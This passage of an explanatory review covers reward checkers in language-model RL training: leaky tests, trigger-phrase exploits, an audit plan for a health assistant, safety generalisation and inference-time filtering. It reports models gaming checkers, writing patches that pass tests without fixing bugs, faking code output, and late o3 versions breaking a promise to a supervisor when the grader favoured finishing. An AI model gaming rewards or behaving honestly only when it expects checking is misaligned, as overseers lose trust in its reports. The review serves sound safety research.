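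Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that generous checkers do more harm than strict ones with the same selection error, and advise developers to err on the strict side. The table supports this only weakly. The sufficiency check and 15 percent misreading had similar selection errors and did about the same damage. The generous check looks worse only after an adjustment for the steps in which the model learned nothing, which made up a third to a half of its runs.

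The second set of experiments, which used different software and added another model, Phi-3.5-mini, gives better evidence. With matched settings, the sufficiency check lowered the score by 0.083 and 0.093 compared with exact training, while 15 percent misreading lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012. The sufficiency check lowered the score in all ten new runs, and in seven of them the drop was more than twice its standard error.

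The size of the damage did not replicate. It was between 0.02 and 0.10 in the new runs, compared with 0.22 in the original ones, and the team ruled out several explanations without finding the cause. The audit gave similar results on 14 real access policies, but the task there was too easy for training to show much. All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters, and explaining access decisions is a narrow task.

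### Random mistakes and learnable ones

Many earlier studies treated a checker's mistakes as random. Suppose a checker passes 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, regardless of their content. A right answer then earns 0.5 more reward than a wrong one on average, instead of the 1 more it would earn with a perfect checker. The learning signal is half as strong but still favors right answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that the difference between these two pass rates determines how fast the model learns. If the difference is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. A developer can therefore judge a checker with random mistakes mostly by its two overall pass rates, although Gupta and Joshi note that such mistakes can also lower the final score when training has a KL penalty or a fixed budget.

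Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random checker mistakes on short programming problems. When they reversed every test result in a random 20 percent of answer groups, Qwen3-8B still finished within one point of its score with correct tests, though the uncertainty allowed for a loss of almost three points. Reversing the results of individual answers was more harmful. Even at a rate of 10 percent, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, probably because it scrambles the ranking within a group.

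Plesner and colleagues redrew these errors each time, so the model had no pattern to exploit. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter LLM judge, the model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards rose. Despite the paper's title, they don't claim robustness to persistent biases.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted persistent errors in a checker for long sums. One version passed any answer containing "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, the model got 85.6 percent of sums right after training with a correct checker, 64.3 percent with the "Certainly" error and 0.6 percent with the "python" error.

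The outcomes differed because of what the model did alongside each word. It could write "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly, but to include "python", it learned to write code it couldn't run and make up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse answers containing a trigger are than their group, according to a correct checker. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, and those with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out.

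Another of their checkers accepted sums that were slightly too high or too low. When they narrowed it to accept near misses on one side only, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained model did worse, probably because the rewards consistently pushed its answers in one direction.

Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When a checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But these models had no reward for declining to answer. When abstaining is an option, false rejections can do severe damage. A model trained with the literal answer matcher learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything.

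### Tests that pass wrong programs

Faulty checkers arise naturally in programming, because a few tests can't cover everything a program should do. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a report on a coding model, describes model-written tests that let faulty fixes through during reinforcement learning.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, checked whether a developer could find gaps in the tests before training. An untrained model wrote 16 programs for each of a set of short Python exercises. Zhang then measured what share of the programs that passed the original three or so tests failed a much larger set of about 100. This share predicted well where training would later reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the exercises that this audit flagged, 46 percent of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2 percent on the others.

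Zhang then trained one copy of the model with the original tests and another with the larger set. The first copy earned 8.4 points more reward during training, and about half of its undeserved rewards went to programs with real bugs. On new problems, however, the two models' scores differed by only 0.2 points. The audit had predicted where the reward would be wrong, but those errors did little damage over 400 training steps in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

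The model already wrote most of the wrong programs before training. When right and wrong programs both pass, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the model towards the wrong ones. The wrong programs also shared no common trick for the model to learn. On one of the worst exercises, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different.

A deliberate search finds more gaps in a checker than ordinary sampling does. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 real software bugs without fixing the bugs. A patch counted as a success if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent of the bugs, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 percent. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, and the stronger model's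 rate falls to 21.8 percent if only differences on inputs described in the bug report are counted. An audit's result therefore depends on which model writes the patches as well as on the tests.

### Why the error rate is a poor guide

Suppose 2 percent of the health assistant's answers contain a phrase that always makes the checker pass them, and all of these answers are wrong. If the model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, 2 in every 32 passing answers are wrong. If it answers a question correctly 1 percent of the time, 2 in every 3 passing answers are wrong. The checker's error rate is 2 percent in both cases, but on the harder question training mainly rewards the phrase. Because the same network answers every question, the model can then start using the phrase on easy questions too, whereas a bug that passes only one exercise's tests can't spread to others.

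The rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers also changes as the model learns. In the experiment with near misses, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong sum by about step 50. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's, though that study didn't involve training. In another study they review, a far more accurate checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

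Selection error is more useful because it measures ranking, which training depends on. But it is also an average and depends on which answers the auditor compares. If the auditor includes no padded explanations, the sufficiency check looks nearly perfect.

### An audit for the health assistant

The health assistant has an evidence search for false claims, a program that compares doses with a table, and a language model that grades refusals for criticism. No program can compute the right score for its answers, so people have to supply the judgments. The developer should test each check separately, then test the combined reward:

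1. Sample about 16 answers to each of a few hundred questions from the model that is about to be trained. Include enough questions about children's doses to measure that topic separately.

2. Make altered copies with known faults. Multiply a dose by ten, delete a warning, add ten true but irrelevant claims, or replace the answer with a blank. Add "Most people would have asked their doctor first" to a polite refusal. Rajan used this approach on 40 scientific tasks by corrupting correct results, and five graders accepted clearly wrong ones that attacks by language models had missed. Also include good answers in unusual wording, to catch false rejections.

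3. Ask doctors which of two answers is better, without showing them the checker's scores. For the rule about criticism, ask ordinary users. A language model shouldn't settle these questions alone. In Rajan's study, a judge's claims that a new test would block a bad patch were wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that running the test could settle.

4. Calculate the selection error. If the checker ranks 12 of 200 pairs wrongly and ties on 20, the error is (12 + 10)/200, or 11 percent, give or take about four points. Repeat the calculation for each topic and each type of fault. Then count false passes and false rejections separately to see whether the checker is too generous or too strict.

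5. Run a few training steps and count the groups in which every answer earns the same reward, since those teach the model nothing.

6. For each kind of false pass, find out how often the model already produces it and whether those answers are otherwise better or worse than average. First fix any trick that works on every question, such as "I don't know", even if it is rare.

7. Repair the check, then run it again on the good answers. In Rajan's study, 62 percent of the repair tests written by a model failed the correct fix. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes new tests that caught a wrong program but ran so slowly that most correct ones failed too. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, whose small experiments compare loose and strict versions of the same checkers, also warns that a stricter one may reject valid answers. Search for new tricks as well.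 Gupta and Joshi describe judges trained to resist known trick phrases that still accepted newly discovered ones 9 to 31 percent of the time.

8. Repeat the test on fresh answers during training, again with doctors choosing between them. The stopping signal for rubrics can't replace this test. If the reward rises while the doctors' opinion of the answers falls, stop and repair the check. Adding a few trusted judgments may not be enough. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct checker at every tenth step rescued the runs that had stalled, but preventing a collapse took one at every second step.

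## Do rules learned in training hold in new situations?

Even a checker that passes this audit no longer checks answers after training ends, unless the developer also runs it on the finished model's answers. PPO, GRPO and DPO, with or without constraints, change the probabilities of the model's answers. The trained model doesn't compare an answer with the rule unless it has learned to do so.

The formula for the ideal policy adjusts the probabilities for each prompt separately, using that prompt's rewards, so the model's behaviour on a prompt that never came up in training depends on how the network generalises from the prompts that did. The health assistant may have learned to give the right answer to "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" The same rule needs to hold when a parent describes a child's fever for three paragraphs and mentions the dose in passing, but the network receives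 very different text. Testing the policy on held-back prompts doesn't show that the rule will hold in use, because the results are reliable only if users send the same kinds of prompts.

### The same rule in different words

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured how much wording affects a model's performance. They wrote each safety scenario, moral dilemma or maths problem in several ways and counted it as solved only if the model got every version right. Some versions, called anchors, were multiple-choice or similar questions that a program could mark. The others were open requests, some worded adversarially, and most needed a language model to judge the answers.

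The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on all these versions with ordinary GRPO. On safety prompts like those in training, it got 97 percent of individual prompts right and solved 71 percent of scenarios, meaning it got every version of the scenario right. On prompts the researchers produced with different models and procedures, it got 73 percent of individual prompts right but solved only 14 percent of scenarios.

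An obvious remedy is to penalise differences in score between versions of the same problem. But a model can also shrink the difference by getting worse at the multiple-choice version. Wang and colleagues prevent this with a method called AIR (anchor invariance regularisation), which adds a penalty for each open version:

(average anchor reward − average open reward)²

The anchor reward is held fixed when the update is calculated, so the penalty changes only how the model answers open versions. If the anchors average 0.9 and an open version averages 0.6, the penalty raises the probability of open answers that earned a reward. If the open version averages 0.9 and the anchors 0.6, the penalty lowers that probability, on the assumption that the judge is too generous. It does the same when the high score is deserved, so it could hold back a model that explains doses better than it picks them from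 a list.

The table shows the share of problems on which the model got every version right:

| Training | Safety, familiar prompts | Safety, new prompts | Moral dilemmas, new prompts | Maths, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.2% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO, differences penalised equally | 35.4% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with AIR | 84.6% | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

All three models trained on the same groups of prompts, so the added penalty accounts for the differences. AIR helped a lot, but the model still got at least one version wrong in 39 percent of the new safety scenarios. The new prompts covered the same three subjects as the old ones, so the test shows more about new wording than about new kinds of problem.

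In another experiment, Wang and colleagues deliberately broke the judge so that it gave full marks to any open answer containing a stock refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". The anchors kept their proper checks. The model learned to collect nearly all of this reward both with and without AIR. A stricter judge found that the model trained without AIR had learned little about safety, while the one trained with AIR gave much safer answers. The paper plots these results without giving numbers, but they suggest that a few reliable checks can partly make up for a bad judge.

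The developer must be able to put the same rule in both forms. This is easy for doses, which fit into multiple-choice questions. A developer could also ask the assistant to pick out the refusal that criticises the user, but the answer key would again come from people's judgments.

### Teaching a model to check its own answers

A model that refuses harmful requests may not be able to recognise a harmful answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, gave reasoning models a safety policy and asked them to judge answers against it. Their 14-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 71 before safety training, compared with 60 for random guessing. Training on examples of safe answers and GRPO with a safety reward both made the model's own answers much safer, but the first lowered its F1 score to 54 and the second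 raised it only to 73.

Their method, SInternal, first trains the model to judge answers. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 compares them with the written policy, explains any violation and gives a verdict. The researchers then train the model to reproduce about 6,000 of these explanations and verdicts. At this stage, they don't train it to imitate safe answers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can follow. A separate safety model gives a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and a refusal of a harmless request also gets 0. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter model. Fortress is a set of adversarial requests, and the next column covers attacks designed specifically for reasoning models:

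| Training | Fortress attacks that succeeded | Reasoning-model attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.6% | 100% | 95.6% |
| Safe example answers | 28.2% | 100% | 94.0% |
| SInternal | 19.2% | 90% | 98.0% |
| GRPO | 12.2% | 96% | 99.2% |
| Safe example answers, then GRPO | 7.8% | 98% | 96.0% |
| SInternal, then GRPO | 5.2% | 62% | 99.2% |

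Training the model to judge answers made its own answers safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. After GRPO, the advantage over training on example answers was under three points on Fortress. It was much larger on the attacks designed for reasoning models, although most of those attacks still succeeded.

The written explanations seem to matter more than the verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues removed the explanations from the training data, 46.8 percent of Fortress attacks succeeded, not much better than with no training. Removing the verdicts made no difference on Fortress, though it hurt performance more on plainly harmful requests. Pass-or-fail signals still seem able to teach a rule that generalises, since GRPO alone used only such a signal and did better on Fortress than SInternal alone.

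Training also made the model more likely to consider the safety of its own answer without being prompted. On adversarial requests, it did so in 50 percent of its reasoning traces, up from 16 percent before training, and when it did, the final answer was safe 99 percent of the time. The paper's figures imply that answers without a visible check also became safer, rising from about 17 to 58 percent safe, so the visible checks explain only part of the improvement.

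Good behaviour may carry over to more situations than these tests of wording and attacks can show. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness, and reported improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in fields the training hadn't covered. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using their own data because the details of OpenAI's are unknown. They got much weaker results on other models. They suspect this is because their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models and newer models have less room to improve.

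### What else a model learns from a checker

One model may avoid false claims because they are false, and another because a fact-checker would catch them. The fact-checker rewards both equally, and they may behave the same throughout training, differing only when a check seems unlikely.

The second tendency, which researchers call *reward-seeking*, is to work out what the grader rewards and act on that. A grader is any automated process that scores a model's answers. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A health assistant that pads its answers with trivial facts is reward hacking, even if it has no concept of a grader. One that leaves out an invented dose only because a fact-checker would notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, because it gives the answer the developer wanted.

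Since the answers can look the same, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences were swapped. If each copy uses the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the leadership's. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

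The researchers needed the conflict between the two authorities because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. They also tested the method on models they had each trained to please one of three groups: graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, which targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users or leadership. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents.

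In a test of honesty, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents claimed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it trained on any documents. It became honest after training on documents that claimed the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also claimed that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. A developer who tested honesty only where the model expected a reward for it could badly overestimate how honest the model would be elsewhere.

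Training a model to cheat on tests made it shift further towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a version trained to reward hack. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained version.

Grader awareness doesn't always show in a model's written reasoning. The paper cites an Anthropic finding that about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of it, although neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

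The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it during a training course, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but it didn't appear. The difference could come from the model, the amount of training or the way vigji taught the beliefs, so this result doesn't overturn the one for o3. It does give some reason to doubt that every model trained on verifiable rewards becomes a reward-seeker.

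Reward-seeking may grow during training because it can help on every task. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own checker. A trick that fools one checker earns extra reward on only one kind of task, while working out what the current checker rewards can earn extra reward on all of them. In a toy mathematical model from *Physics of RL*, an informal post, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough.

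Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Developers usually add variety to make a rule hold in new situations, so doing this could also encourage reward-seeking.

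Whether programs or learned reward models encourage reward-seeking more remains unknown. Neither van der Weij and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues set out to compare the two. The invented documents described an automated code grader, but a reward-seeking model could just as well learn what a reward model scores highly.

### Checking when the model answers

A developer who doesn't want to rely on generalisation can check every answer. The simplest way is an output filter, which withholds any finished answer that fails the check. Users then never see an answer the checker rejects, whatever the prompt and whatever the model learned in training, but they can still see false answers that the checker passes.

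Suppose the health assistant answers one question 1,000 times and 100 of the answers are false. The checker rejects 80 of the false answers and 45 of the 900 correct ones, so users see 875 answers, of which 20, or 2.3 percent, are false. Ideal training against the same checker, with a very small KL penalty, gives exactly the same result on that question because it conditions the model's answers on passing. Adding the same checker as a filter then blocks nothing, since all of the trained model's answers already pass.

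The filter is useful on questions that training didn't cover, where the model may have generalised badly. To catch the checker's mistakes, a developer needs a second checker that makes different ones.

A filter also has drawbacks. In the example, it blocks 125 of the 1,000 answers, and each time the system must try again or give no answer. The check delays every answer, briefly if it uses a dose table and for longer if it requires an evidence search.

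*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes LARA, which applies a constraint at answer time without changing the model. Like Safe RLHF, it uses a reward model and a cost model. The developer first collects 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and searches for the multiplier λ that brings the average cost down to the limit. From then on, the system generates 20 answers to every question and shows the one with the highest reward − λ × cost.

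For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a limit of −4, λ was about 0.6. With the scores from the earlier opioid example, this value is just large enough for the polite refusal to outscore the instructions, 2.2 to 1.8.

LARA can choose only from what the model writes. As the researchers tightened the limit, the multiplier rose slowly and then shot up:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost achieved |
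|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | None works | – |

LARA chooses among 20 answers, so if none of them is safe, no multiplier can make it show a safe one. If the health assistant gets a particular dose wrong 99 percent of the time, all 20 answers will be wrong 82 percent of the time. A filter could withhold them all, but LARA always shows one.

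LARA's guarantee is also weaker than a filter's, because it covers only the average cost, and only for prompts like those used to set λ. The guarantee applies when the system chooses between complete answers. LARA can also guide the model word by word, but the paper calls this method a heuristic and gives no guarantee for it. The researchers trained the cost model on comparisons alone, so a limit of −4 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm.

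The main computational burden is writing and scoring 20 answers for each one a user sees, but changing the limit requires no retraining. Once the sample answers were ready, the search for λ took about two minutes, even with 10,000 repetitions to measure its uncertainty. A developer who changes the safety policy itself would still need a new cost model.

Choosing between whole answers worked better than the word-by-word methods, but Safe RLHF, which writes only one answer to each question, had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA's measured benefit depended on the judge. Separate reward and cost models from the group behind Safe RLHF rated answers chosen without a safety penalty as highly harmful and those chosen with LARA's multiplier as much safer, but GPT-4o mini's ratings hardly changed with the multiplier.

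The paper argues that GPT-4o mini tends to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models' ratings. The paper may be right, but the separate models come from the same line of work as LARA's cost model and could share its mistakes.
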